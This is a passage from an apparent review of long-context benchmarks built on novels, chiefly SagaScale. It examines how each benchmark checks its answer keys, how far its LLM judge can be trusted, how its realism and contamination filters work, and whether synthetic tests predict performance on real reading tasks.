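The scores measure consistency, not accuracy. A model that misunderstands a chapter in the same way both times loses no points. Each model also has its own answer key, so ranking models against one another is risky. Hamilton and colleagues list the lack of human-checked answers as a key limitation.

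The problem is clearest for character locations, where no model scored above 0.27 in any length band, including the shortest novels. The models may have lost track of the characters when reading whole books, or the chapter-by-chapter answers may themselves have been poor. Adding up the time in each chapter is also a doubtful way to measure how much time a story covers, since it can miss a ten-year gap between chapters or count a flashback as new time.

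### Checking the answer key

As an outside check, a web-searching model, GPT-4o Search Preview, has to confirm each question-answer pair in SagaScale. Du and colleagues argue that this doesn't make the benchmark easier, because confirming an answer is much simpler than finding one, and the checker can draw on far more than the novel.

They are right about difficulty, but the answer check isn't independent of the plot summaries used to write the questions. Suppose a Wikipedia editor confuses two sisters in a summary. DeepSeek-R1 may write a question based on the mistake, and the web search may then seem to confirm it by returning the same page or one that copied it. The passages from the novel could reveal the error, but only if they cover that part of the plot.

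The check also discards correct questions about details that no website mentions. Models are least likely to answer these questions from memory, so the contamination filter has to remove a larger share of the questions that remain.

The authors examined 100 of the surviving pairs by hand and judged every question objective and answerable from the novel, but they found errors in five pairs. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11% for the error rate, so roughly 25 to 125 of the 1,124 answers could be wrong. The paper doesn't explain how the checkers verified each answer, or whether they had read the novels. Some of the errors are probably a side effect of filtering out memorised answers, which is unlikely to remove a question whose listed answer is wrong, as a later section explains.

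The paper prints a question about Toad's escape, from *The Wind in the Willows*, under *Oliver Twist*, but this is probably a mistake in the figure rather than one of these errors. SagaScale includes both novels, with ten questions about *The Wind in the Willows* and two about *Oliver Twist*, so the question may well be filed correctly in the data. The web-searching model also received the novel's title with each question and answer, and should have rejected this pair if the title was wrong. The figure's caption also suggests carelessness, because it repeats the previous figure's caption and describes coloured examples that aren't there. If the released file has the same mistake, models have been given the wrong novel for this question.

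The question has another weakness. It asks what event leads the engine driver to let Toad escape, and the reference answer is that the train passes through a tunnel. In the novel, the driver suggests jumping off after the tunnel because a train full of policemen is catching up with them. A judge following the key would probably mark a reader wrong for giving the pursuit as the answer, even though that reader would have understood the scene.

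Karpinska and colleagues could check NoCha's labels more independently because their checkers knew the books. A second reader for each of six novels judged a total of 152 claims, and these readers agreed with the original label on 148. The other four may be mistakes in the answer key or lapses by the second reader. Two of the researchers then reviewed every pair in the benchmark and resolved unclear cases, so the final error rate may be even lower.

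Wang and colleagues also had second readers answer multiple-choice questions about novels they knew but hadn't annotated. Agreement was very high, but multiple choice is a lenient test of an answer key, because a reader can pick the closest of four options even if the wording is poor. The paper's human baseline is 97% for multiple-choice questions and 90% for short written answers. A model that scores 90% on the written version has therefore matched human readers, and it's hard to tell how much of the remaining 10% is due to flawed questions.

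NarrativeQA shows what can happen without this kind of review. A second worker checked whether each question could be answered from the summary, and only 2.3% were rejected. Years later, *LiteraryQA* (Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli, 2025) rechecked the test set and found many more problems. Eight of the 177 books in the test set had a summary of a different work, which made 320 questions unanswerable from the text supplied.

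They removed those books, along with plays and other texts that weren't prose stories, and had Claude 3.5 Haiku look for faults in the remaining 4,223 pairs. It changed 1,608 of them, or 38%. The 38% figure overstates the error rate, because many of the changes only reworded a pair that was already acceptable. When two of the authors examined 583 of the original pairs, one rejected 20% of the questions and the other 15%. They applied a stricter standard than the original workers had, counting misspelled names and bad grammar as faults as well as false assumptions.

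The annotators accepted about 96% of Claude's repairs when it had changed only the question or only the answer, but just 65% when it had changed both, so the team dropped all 308 pairs in which both had changed. The cleaned version, LiteraryQA, has 3,785 pairs from 138 books. The team checked the pairs against summaries, so any errors in the summaries remain.

| Benchmark | Checked by | Sample | Problems found | 95% interval |
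|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoCha | Second readers | 152 claims | 4 disputed labels | 1–7% |
| SagaScale | Its authors | 100 pairs | 5 not fully correct | 2–11% |
| CLIPPER | Its authors | 66 claims | 6 invalid | 4–18% |
| NarrativeQA | Bonomo and colleagues | 583 questions | 86 or 115 unacceptable, depending on the annotator | 12–23% |

The checkers used different standards, and the first three intervals overlap, so the table doesn't show that NoCha's key is more accurate than SagaScale's. A builder would need to check several hundred more items from either benchmark to find out.

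### How far to trust the judge

SagaScale uses GPT-4o as its judge, which accepts a reply if it addresses the question directly, captures the main point of the reference answer and doesn't contradict that answer.

Cohen's kappa, which was 0.92 for GPT-4o and the human markers on a sample of 100 replies, has this formula:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of replies on which the two markers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its totals of passes and fails but assigned them at random. Suppose GPT-4o and the human markers each accept 60% of replies. They would agree on 52% by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so a kappa of 0.92 would mean that they actually agreed on about 96%.

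That is good enough for most purposes, but the test was favourable because Du and colleagues confirmed that every reference answer in the sample was completely correct. The kappa therefore doesn't cover cases like Toad's, where the reference answer is questionable and a good reply doesn't match it.

Bonomo and colleagues found much weaker agreement on LiteraryQA. They collected seven models' answers to 500 questions, and two of the authors scored each answer from 1 to 5. They then used Kendall's tau to compare the models' ranking by automatic markers with their ranking by human scores. A tau of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

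| Marker | Without the book's summary | With the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference answer | 0.06 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Prometheus 2, a small open model trained for marking | 0.45 | 0.69 |

A tau of 0.33 means the judge and the humans agree on which of two models is better about two thirds of the time, and a tau of 0.69 means they agree about 84% of the time. These estimates are very uncertain because there were only seven models to rank. For Prometheus 2 with the summary, the 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 0.98.

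The results don't contradict SagaScale's, because ranking models of similar ability is harder than accepting or rejecting single replies, and SagaScale allows only numbers, names and short phrases as answers. That restriction makes marking reliable but excludes many questions that readers care about, such as why a character changes her mind. NoCha needs no judge because models answer only "true" or "false".

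All three judges did better when they also had a summary of the book. Bonomo and colleagues explain that a question may have several valid answers, and a judge with the summary can accept one that the key leaves out. SagaScale could easily try this, since it already has a summary of every novel. It would help with replies that are right but unexpected, but not when the summary itself is wrong, because the judge would then be relying on the same source as the faulty answer.

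## Judging whether the questions are realistic

A question can have a correct, verified answer and still be one that no reader would ask. Few benchmark builders test for this, and the gap is easy to miss because "realistic" has at least three meanings. It can describe a text people wrote for readers, a task people do outside a laboratory, or a question someone would want answered.

### Text, task and question

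A benchmark can be realistic in one of these ways and not in the others. For example, some of RULER's tests use real essays, but the model has to find a number that a tester inserted, which is not why people read essays.

Some workplace benchmarks pair a real task with an invented text. *CorporateBench* (Labutov, 2026) tests models on questions about the generated documents of four fictional firms, with at least 230,000 documents in the largest collection. Searching company files is ordinary office work, even if a program produced the files. *HANDBOOK.md* (Chen, 2026) tests models on routine jobs in insurance, logistics and other fields, which they must do while following a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The ten companies are fictional, and Chen changed the rules for every task so that a memorised handbook wouldn't help. The best of thirty model configurations met every requirement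 in only 36.2% of trials.

Real questions can also be paired with an artificial long text. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses several existing question sets, including Natural Questions, which consists of queries people typed into Google. The input is made long by joining 100-word passages from Wikipedia. One passage contains the answer, and the others look relevant but don't contain it. The people who typed the queries wanted the answers, but they wouldn't read hundreds of loose passages in a row to find them.

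Novels are natural texts, and students and book clubs do ask questions about them, but the questions people write for a benchmark aren't always realistic. People who know they are writing a test tend to write questions that suit a test. NovelQA's annotators had read their books, yet many of their questions are about how many times something happens, which few readers would wonder about.

Du and colleagues use "realistic" to describe a benchmark's task in their comparison table and individual questions in their realism filter. They then check the finished benchmark for diversity, non-contamination, difficulty, answerability, objectivity and correctness, but not for realism, although "realistic" appears in the paper's title.

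### Counting search results

SagaScale's realism filter has three steps. A language model picks out the keywords in a question, dropping any words that don't affect its meaning and shortening the rest. Software then searches Google for those keywords, and the number of results becomes the question's popularity score. Finally, the filter keeps the question if its score is at least 0.01% of the highest score for any question about the same novel:

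score ≥ 0.0001 × (highest score for that novel)

Du and colleagues compare questions within each book because some novels have a much larger online presence than others. If the top question about a novel returned 20 million results, for example, any other question about it would need at least 2,000.

They print four examples, two that the filter kept and two that it dropped.

| Question, shortened | Novel | Result |
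|---|---|---|
| How many children does Dr Holmes have? | *Mrs Dalloway* | Kept |
| Why couldn't the defence prove what Sara Macallan wanted arsenic for? | *The Law and the Lady* | Kept |
| Which direction must travellers take for the easier route from Burgdale to Shadowy Vale? | *The Roots of the Mountains* | Dropped |
| In which city, where his mother also lived, was Gaston de Lancy buried? | *The Trail of the Serpent* | Dropped |

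Du and colleagues argue that the dropped questions concern negligible details or read like exam questions, and that the kept ones are natural and focus on important characters or plot points. The arsenic question supports them, since the novel is about a woman trying to clear her husband of poisoning his first wife. The question about Gaston de Lancy is indeed clumsy.

The other two examples are less convincing. Dr Holmes treats a traumatised war veteran, and the number of his children has no bearing on the story, so it is as minor a detail as the route to Shadowy Vale. The wording is a more likely reason for the different results. "Holmes" and "children" are common words that appear together on many pages about other people, while William Morris made up the names Burgdale and Shadowy Vale.

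If so, the filter penalises fantasy and other fiction with invented names, whatever the question is about. Du and colleagues don't say whether they added the novel's title to each search. The title would remove many irrelevant pages but wouldn't solve the problem, because any page with the full text of *Mrs Dalloway* contains nearly all the words in every question about the novel.

Another problem with result counts is that they estimate how many pages contain certain words, while a benchmark builder wants to know how many people would ask the question. The number of people who typed a similar query would be a better measure, though still imperfect, since readers also ask friends and teachers. A high result count may also mean that a model has memorised the answer.

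The 0.01% threshold seems arbitrary. Du and colleagues give no reason for it and don't report what happens at 0.1% or 0.001%. Because the cutoff depends on a single top score, one question with very common keywords can raise it for every other question about that novel. If all the questions about a book contain rare names, the cutoff may be so low that even the dullest ones pass.

It's also unclear how much difference the filter makes. Du and colleagues give no separate figure for it, and the earlier web check had probably already removed many obscure questions.

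A small reader study would settle most of these doubts. Researchers could show readers of a novel two questions about it, one that the filter kept and one that it dropped, and ask which they would be more likely to ask. With 200 choices, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, small enough to distinguish a useful filter from random selection. Du and colleagues report no such study, so their only evidence that the filter works is the four examples.

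### Asking whether a curious reader would ask

A builder can instead have a model judge the question directly. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *DR Pixel* for a benchmark of questions about scientific papers. They wanted the questions to be driven by curiosity rather than by evidence already on the page, so the model that wrote them saw only a paper's abstract and some facts from the full text. NarrativeQA's workers similarly wrote questions from summaries alone.

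Each draft question then went through a series of automatic checks. In the realism check, a model that saw only the original abstract judged whether a curious reader would plausibly ask the question. This check removed more questions than any other, rejecting over two thirds of those that reached it and reducing the share of drafts remaining from 85.43% to 26.79%.

Model-written questions may therefore be much less natural than their builders assume, even when the instructions aim for curiosity. If SagaScale's 1,124 questions passed the check at the same rate, only about 350 would remain. The comparison is loose because papers differ from novels. The check may also be too strict, since someone who has read the whole paper might ask about a surprising result on page nine that a reader of the abstract wouldn't know about.

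Hu and colleagues also treat content and wording as separate problems. One check replaces names coined in the paper, which an outsider wouldn't know, and another discards questions that a model can't reword to sound natural. A process like this might have shortened the question about Gaston de Lancy and kept it, whereas SagaScale's filter can only keep or drop questions, not reword them.

People then reviewed 1,036 questions that had passed every automatic check. They accepted 107 unchanged, edited 393 and rejected 536. The main reasons for rejection were answers that contradicted the paper, questions that no single page could settle, and answers too open-ended to mark reliably. These results don't show that the realism check failed, but reviewers still had over 170 hours of work to do after it, at about ten minutes a question.

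Adapting the check to novels would need care. A person reading an abstract is deciding what to look for in a paper, while people usually ask about a novel during or after reading it. A blurb leaves out the ending, so it would give the model too little to judge from. A plot summary would cover more, but SagaScale's questions come from plot summaries, so nearly all of them might seem natural to ask. A builder could get around this by using a summary from a different source and comparing the model's judgements with those of a few dozen readers before relying on them.

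### Whether a natural question needs the whole book

A question can be natural without requiring much reading. Hu and colleagues, for example, designed every question to have its evidence on a single page. A reader returning to a novel after a week may ask who a character is, which one sentence may answer. Another may ask why a marriage failed, which could take most of the book to explain.

The best evidence on what readers write comes from Karpinska and colleagues' NoCha, where annotators judged that nearly half of a sample of claim pairs required reasoning over the whole book. The sample had only 121 pairs, from eight novels, so the true share could be between about 39% and 57%.

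That share probably overstates how often ordinary readers' questions need the whole book, because NoCha's readers were writing claims to test a model. Even so, half of their claims needed no more than a passage to verify. A benchmark builder who wants to test understanding of a whole novel can't assume that realistic questions will require the whole book, and has to measure separately how much of it each question needs.

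SagaScale has no such measurement, but its single-search results are another sign that a few passages are enough to answer many of its questions. On two thirds of the questions, the models were either all right or all wrong, so whether the passages contained the answer seems to have mattered more than which model read them.

Qin and colleagues propose a more exact way to describe what a question demands. Their benchmark, LURCH, combines 6,550 questions from 17 existing tasks and marks the passages that support each answer. From these, they calculate two quantities:

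Scope = S / L

Dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

L is the length of the text in tokens, and S is the number of tokens in the supporting passages. H is the distance from the start of the first supporting passage to the end of the last. Scope is therefore the share of the text that the supporting passages take up, and dispersion is the share of the remaining text that lies between the first and last of them.

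Suppose a reader asks which of two sisters marries first in a novel of 100,000 tokens. One wedding takes up tokens 10,001 to 10,200 and the other tokens 60,001 to 60,200. The two passages total 400 tokens (S), so the scope is 0.4%. The stretch from the start of the first to the end of the second is 50,200 tokens (H), so the dispersion is 49,800 / 99,600, or 0.5. If the second wedding began 200 tokens after the first ended, the scope would be the same but the dispersion would fall to 0.002.

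Qin and colleagues also measure reasoning depth, the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step depends on the one before. Finding both sisters' wedding dates counts as one step because neither search depends on the other. Comparing the dates is a second step, so the depth is two. Adding a third sister would increase the scope but not the depth.

Dispersion depends only on where the evidence starts and ends. A question about the opening and closing pages and a question with evidence in every chapter both score almost 1, so scope is needed to tell them apart. In LURCH, the median scope is 0.66%, and 65% of the questions have a depth of two or more.

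To find out which properties make questions harder, they tested four models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family. They then fitted this regression:

expected score = σ(a + b + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄)

The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The terms a and b allow for differences between tasks and between models, and the four x values are the question's length, scope, dispersion and depth on a logarithmic scale. The table gives the predicted change in score when one property rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile within its task and the others stay the same.

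| Property | Change in score, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Context length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |

Each property is associated with lower scores, and scope and depth matter about as much as length. The effects also add up. Models scored 3.6 points above their average for a task on questions low in both scope and dispersion, and 2.9 points below it on questions high in both.

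Longer texts also lowered scores more when the evidence was spread out. Between fairly short and fairly long texts, scores fell by 2.01 points when dispersion was high and by 1.13 points when it was low. Qin and colleagues call the first a sharp decline and the second relative stability, which is strong wording for a difference of less than one point.

The study has other limits for anyone building a benchmark from novels. Only about 250 of its 6,550 questions concern novels, and it measures associations rather than causes. Adding scope, dispersion and depth to a regression that already included task, model and length improved its predictions only slightly. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, greater scope was even associated with higher scores.

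LURCH may also leave out the broadest questions. Where a source didn't mark its own evidence, one model picked out passages and another had to answer correctly from them three times in a row. A question that depends on hundreds of small hints, such as when a narrator starts to seem unreliable, would probably fail that check. This may be one reason the gap between NoCha's sentence-level and whole-book pairs is so much larger, at about 18 percentage points. But NoCha also compares two extremes, and only 15 of the 121 annotated pairs are in the easier group.

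Measuring scope and dispersion is still worthwhile because it shows what a benchmark tests. NovelQA's annotators recorded evidence for each answer, so its builders could calculate both fairly easily. For SagaScale, someone would first have to find the evidence for 1,124 answers.

### The dispute over synthetic tests

All this work on realistic questions raises the issue of whether a benchmark needs them. In a synthetic test, a program writes the text and the questions. It can set the exact length, put the evidence wherever the tester wants and produce as many questions as needed. The answers don't exist until the test begins, so a model can't have memorised them.

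RULER shows how varied program-generated tasks can be. Its 13 tasks cover retrieval, following chains of references, collecting information from many places and answering questions. In *HELM Long Context*, Mai and Attia (2025) chose two of them for a Stanford leaderboard. Both reuse public question sets, even though this protects less well against memorised answers. The leaderboard also includes two tasks based on novels and one on finding items in long conversations.

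Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, tried to fix the weaknesses of older synthetic tests. They point out that the planted sentence doesn't match its surroundings and that models retrieve numbers more easily than other facts. Their benchmark, LongBioBench, hides one invented biography among many others, so the target resembles the text around it. Questions range from a person's hobby to the age difference between two people.

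This design lets researchers compare scores on the same tasks at different lengths. Almost every model scored nearly 100% on most of the tasks when the text was 2,000 tokens long, so lower scores on longer versions must come mainly from the added length. A novel doesn't allow this comparison, so when a model fails a question about *Bleak House*, the cause could be the length, the old-fashioned prose, the complicated plot or a bad answer key.

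The main argument against synthetic tests is that they poorly predict performance on real tasks. Yen and colleagues reached this conclusion after testing 59 models. Most had perfect scores on the basic needle test, so it couldn't distinguish between them. RULER ranked Gemini 1.5 Flash above the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, the opposite of what most users would expect.

Karpinska and colleagues compared RULER with NoCha for the five models that had results on both, using texts of about 128,000 tokens.

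| Model | RULER | NoCha |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.4% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.2% | 40.2% |
| Command R | 76.0% | 19.6% |
| Command R+ | 63.1% | 17.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 43.3% | 9.3% |

"One Thousand and One Pairs", the paper that introduced NoCha, concludes that synthetic retrieval tests aren't enough to evaluate reasoning over a whole document. The scores support this, since a model that got 76% on RULER, a synthetic benchmark, did worse on NoCha than the 25% expected from guessing.

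Both benchmarks put the five models in the same order, but this gives synthetic tests little support. The match would happen by luck only once in 120 times, yet three of the five models scored below chance on NoCha, so their order there is weak evidence of how well they read. With a simpler prompt, Phi-3-mini overtook Command R+. The benchmarks agree meaningfully only in separating the top two models from the rest, which almost any test would have done.

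A stronger reply is that scores on realistic tests don't predict one another well either. Yen and colleagues found low correlations between HELMET's categories, which include summarising, answering questions about long documents and sorting passages by relevance. They also found that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters ranked below one with 8 billion on ∞Bench, which has several tasks based on novels. So a strange ranking isn't enough to show that a test's artificial text is the cause.

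Better design may also make synthetic tests more predictive. Across 12 models, Yang and colleagues found that HELMET scores had a correlation of 0.853 with LongBioBench scores and 0.559 with RULER scores. Twelve models are too few to be sure of the difference, because the 95% intervals overlap, at roughly 0.55 to 0.96 for LongBioBench and 0 to 0.86 for RULER. Yang and colleagues also say that LongBioBench isn't a perfect substitute for real tasks.

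Those who prefer natural tests can answer that someone has to build a realistic benchmark before anyone can check whether a synthetic one predicts results on it. Yen and colleagues kept a few synthetic tasks in HELMET because scores on them correlated well with scores on the realistic tasks, which they could know only after running both. The correlation may also weaken as developers train models to do well on the synthetic tasks.

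Synthetic tests can also be hard. *StateBench* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tests whether models can keep track of things that change over a long text. Ai2 compares this to following a mystery novel in which one character hands another a knife just before a murder. The accompanying paper, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), reports that leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well when values were set once or simply replaced. When a new value depended on an old one, their scores dropped as the text grew longer, and they fell to nearly zero on the hardest problems, which can involve swapping values between variables.

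StateBench also found that its developers' own small models dropped from nearly perfect scores to nearly random ones when the same problems appeared as spreadsheet edits instead of RULER-style prompts. In a blog note, Foma (2026) repeated the comparison with public models on 76 of the easiest problems. A model with 135 million parameters scored 85% in the RULER format and 25% in the spreadsheet format, where guessing would give 20%. A model with 600 million parameters fell only from 100% to 88%. If layout can change a small model's score this much, a score on synthetic problems may not carry over to prose fiction.

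Yen and colleagues recommend real questions over Wikipedia passages joined together as a compromise for developers who need quick results while building a model. These tasks are easy to run and predicted performance on other realistic tasks better than synthetic tasks did. For a benchmark about novels, a synthetic test is more useful as a control. If a model passes a synthetic test of the same length as a novel but fails the questions about that novel, length alone is unlikely to be the reason.

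## Removing questions a model can answer without the book

The simplest way to deal with memorised answers is a contamination filter, which deletes the questions that models answer correctly without the book. The filter takes little compute because the prompts are short, but it can remove most of a benchmark, and the remaining questions aren't a representative sample of the original set.

SagaScale's filter deletes a question if any one of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answers it correctly without the book. Du and colleagues chose these models for their extensive world knowledge. The prompt doesn't offer "I don't know" as a reply.

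### How much of SagaScale survived

| | English | Chinese | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 77 | 26 | 103 |
| Generated pairs | 7,760 | 3,824 | 11,584 |
| Pairs left after all filters | 613 | 511 | 1,124 |
| Retention rate | 7.9% | 13.4% | 9.7% |
| Pairs left per novel | 8.0 | 19.7 | 10.9 |

These retention rates also include losses from the web check and the realism filter. Du and colleagues write that the contamination filter removed most of the generated pairs, but they give no count for any single step. If "most" means more than half, the contamination filter removed between 5,793 and 10,460 pairs, so it kept between 9.7% and 16% of the pairs that reached it.

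Chinese questions made up a third of the generated pairs but 45% of those left after filtering. The most likely reason is that the filter models had memorised less about the Chinese novels. SagaScale includes six Western novels in Chinese translation, among them *Dune* and *The Da Vinci Code*, and these kept an average of 8.0 questions each, the same as the English set. The other 20 books in Chinese kept an average of 23. So how much the models had memorised about a book seems to matter more than the language of the question.

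The *Three-Body* series has 55 questions left after filtering, more than any other title, despite its fame. This may be because a long encyclopedia entry produces more questions to begin with. That explanation is an inference, because the paper doesn't report how many question-answer pairs each novel started with.

The benchmark began with about 100 questions per English novel, but 20 of the 77 novels ended up with three or fewer. *Pride and Prejudice* and *Emma* have two each, and *Moby-Dick* has three, so the benchmark can barely measure how well a model reads some of the best-known novels.

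### What each extra model removes

A short calculation shows how four models can delete so much. Let p be the share of questions that a filter model answers correctly without the book, so that 1 − p is the share it leaves. If the models' successes are independent of one another, the share that survives all of them is the product:

survival = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

When p is 0.4, one model leaves 60% of the questions. Four such models leave 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

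Real models aren't independent, because their developers trained them on many of the same encyclopedia pages, study guides and reviews. If one model can answer a question, the others probably can too. If all four could answer exactly the same 40% of the questions, filtering with the first would remove everything the others could, and 60% would remain.

The true figure is probably in between. Suppose that half of the questions concern well-known facts, which each model gets right with probability 0.7, and half concern obscure facts, which each gets right with probability 0.1. The average p is still 0.4. Filtering with four models would leave 0.3⁴ (0.8%) of the well-known questions and 0.9⁴ (66%) of the obscure ones, or 33% overall.

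| Filter models | Survival if independent | Survival with shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 45% |
| 3 | 22% | 38% |
| 4 | 13% | 33% |

When the models' knowledge overlaps, each extra model removes fewer questions than the one before. Filtering also changes the mix of questions, with those about well-known facts falling from half at the start to about one in eighty after four models.

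Four independent and equally knowledgeable models would each have had to answer between 37% and 44% of the questions without the book for SagaScale's contamination filter to keep between 9.7% and 16% of them. The models' knowledge surely overlapped, so they probably answered more than that. Such rates are believable because GPT-4, an older model, scored 34.3% on NovelQA without the books, and many of NovelQA's questions are about details that no plot summary mentions, whereas SagaScale's questions come from plot summaries.

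### Choosing a deletion rule

Other builders have used different numbers of models and required different levels of agreement.

*RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) began with 1,604 questions about 24 invented case files from criminal, medical and financial investigations, each 50,000 to 100,000 tokens long. Three models tried each question without the file, and a filter flagged the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two models answered correctly, leaving 1,414. No model could have memorised the files, so the filter catches questions that models can guess.

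Qin and colleagues screened LURCH, their collection of existing tasks, with a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that every model needs the text. For most tasks, they counted an answer as correct only if its wording matched the reference answer exactly or almost exactly, so the filter would also have missed answers that the model remembered but phrased differently.

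*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested questions about real PDF documents of 35 to 100 pages by giving them to six models without the documents. Five of the six models came from two developers, and successive versions of a model are likely to share much of their training data, so this amounts to fewer than six independent tests.

| Benchmark | Filter models | Deletes a question when | Share the filter kept |
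|---|---|---|---|
| SagaScale | GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Any one is right | Between 9.7% and 16% |
| RECON | GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | At least two are right | 88.2% |
| LURCH | Gemini 2.5 Pro | It is right | No separate figure |
| DocScope | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rule not stated | No separate figure |

DocScope's final set also has 1,124 questions, but the match with SagaScale is a coincidence.

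RECON's filter removed far less than SagaScale's, partly because its texts are invented and partly because its rule is more lenient. With three independent models that each have a chance p of being right, the share that at least two answer correctly is:

deleted = 3p² − 2p³

At p = 0.4, the two-of-three rule would delete about 35% of the questions and keep 65%, slightly more than filtering with a single model would. Deleting a question when any of the three models was right would keep only 22%.

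The better rule depends mainly on how easy the answers are to guess. A filter deletes a question whether the model remembered the answer or guessed it, and an any-of-four rule gives four chances for a correct guess. The next table shows the share of questions each rule would delete if every model only guessed.

| Type of answer | Chance of a correct guess | One model | Any of four | Two of three |
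|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 50% | 50% | 94% | 50% |
| Four options | 25% | 25% | 68% | 16% |
| Six options | 17% | 17% | 52% | 7% |
| Short open answer, fairly guessable | 5% | 5% | 19% | 1% |

An any-of-four filter would delete nearly every claim from a true-or-false benchmark such as NoCha, even if the models were only guessing. SagaScale can use this filter because its models have to supply a name, number or phrase, which is harder to guess. It must still lose some good questions to lucky guesses, especially those whose answer is a small number, such as how many children a character has.

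Random guessing explains only some of the questions that RECON's filter removed. The 392 single-answer questions have six options each, so guessing would account for about 29 of the 190 flagged questions. Most of the others probably hinted at the answer in their wording, or followed the usual course of an investigation closely enough for a model to work it out. Moharir and colleagues told the models to abstain when they weren't confident and penalised wrong choices, but the models still guessed. On the questions that passed the filter, the three models abstained only 15% to 20% of the time, even though they didn't have the book.

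A two-of-three rule fails to remove questions that only one model can answer from memory. If only one model's training data included a rare study guide, that model would keep its advantage. Du and colleagues' stricter rule is therefore reasonable for a benchmark of novels with short open answers, though a majority rule suits multiple-choice questions better.

### Why some remembered answers get through

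Du and colleagues ran a closed-book test on the finished benchmark, using the same prompt as in the filter. The 16 model configurations scored between 3.8% and 11.7%.

| Model | Used in the filter | Closed-book accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | No | 11.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 10.4% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | Yes, mode not stated | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 7.3% |
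| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4, without reasoning | Yes, mode not stated | 4.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 3.8% |

The paper takes the low maximum closed-book score as proof that the filter works, but it reports no closed-book scores from before filtering, so it doesn't show how far the scores fell.

Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 117 of these questions right on a second attempt, which is odd because the filter had kept only questions it had previously answered incorrectly.

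In SagaScale, the filter models' five configurations average 7.2% on this test, slightly more than the 6.5% for the other eleven. The filter models ought to do worse, because the remaining questions are the ones they mostly failed. Moharir and colleagues describe the filter models' scores on their own benchmark as biased downward by construction for this reason. The filter models in SagaScale may know more than the others, but the result also suggests that a single failed attempt is weak evidence that a model doesn't know the answer.

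A likely explanation is that models answer many questions correctly on some attempts but not on others. Suppose a model always gets 30% of the questions right, gets another 20% right half of the time, and never gets the remaining 50% right. Removing the questions it gets right on one attempt leaves about 60 of every 100, all of which it failed on that attempt. About 10 of those 60 are questions it gets right half of the time. On a second attempt it answers about 5 of those 10 correctly, so its closed-book accuracy is 5/60, or 8.3%, which is close to Gemini's actual score.

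This explanation is inferred, since Du and colleagues report only one closed-book score per configuration. They set the temperature to zero, which reduces the randomness in a model's choice of words and should have made replies more repeatable, although commercial models can still vary from run to run. A change of model version between the filter and the test, or an inconsistent judge, could also have contributed. Claude Opus 4's score depended on its reasoning mode (4.0% in one and 10.0% in the other), and the filter may have used the weaker mode.

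More attempts would catch more of the questions that a model can answer only some of the time, but they would also give each model more chances to guess correctly. With four models, five attempts each and a 5% chance of a lucky guess per attempt, deleting every question that was answered correctly even once would remove 64% of the questions that no model knew. A better rule is to delete a question if any one model answers it correctly at least twice in five attempts. For each model, this rule would catch 81% of the questions it answers correctly half the time, compared with 50% from a single attempt. Across all four models, it would delete only about 9% of the unknown questions by luck, compared with 19% if each model made a single attempt. The extra attempts take little compute because none of them includes the book.

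Repeating the same prompt may still miss answers that a different wording would bring out. Song, Yan and colleagues looked for this effect in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), using 100 multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark. In their clean condition, one copy of a model passed on the question as fully as it could, and another copy answered it. In the noisy condition, one or more copies each deleted part of the question, reworded the rest and added irrelevant text, and the answering copy saw only their combined output.

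Models often scored higher in the noisy condition, even though damaging a question shouldn't make it easier. Song and colleagues conclude that the scattered fragments had reactivated memories of the benchmark. They may be right, but seeing several rewordings might also help a model understand a question it had never seen, and 100 questions is a small sample. The study is more useful as a warning against relying on single prompts than as a measure of how much models remember.

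The warning matters for novels because the open-book test supplies far more cues than the filter does. A model that can't recall a minor character from a one-line question may recall a study guide's account of that character after reading the relevant chapter. Neither SagaScale's filter nor its closed-book test can detect this kind of recall, so a closed-book failure doesn't prove that memory played no part in the open-book answer.

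### How the choice of models dates the filter

A filter removes only the questions that its own models can answer without the book, and other models may be able to answer different ones. The highest closed-book score on SagaScale is o1's, and the tested version, from December 2024, is older than at least three of the four filter models. Du and colleagues' filter therefore let through some questions that other models could already answer without the book when the filter was finished.

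Newer models are a bigger problem because they tend to memorise more of a book's text, as Cooper and colleagues found for Llama, and probably know more about plots too. SagaScale's filter models all date from 2025. Developers have released several generations since, and some of those models may have been trained on the published questions. Later models could score much higher than the 11.7% maximum among those that Du and colleagues tested.

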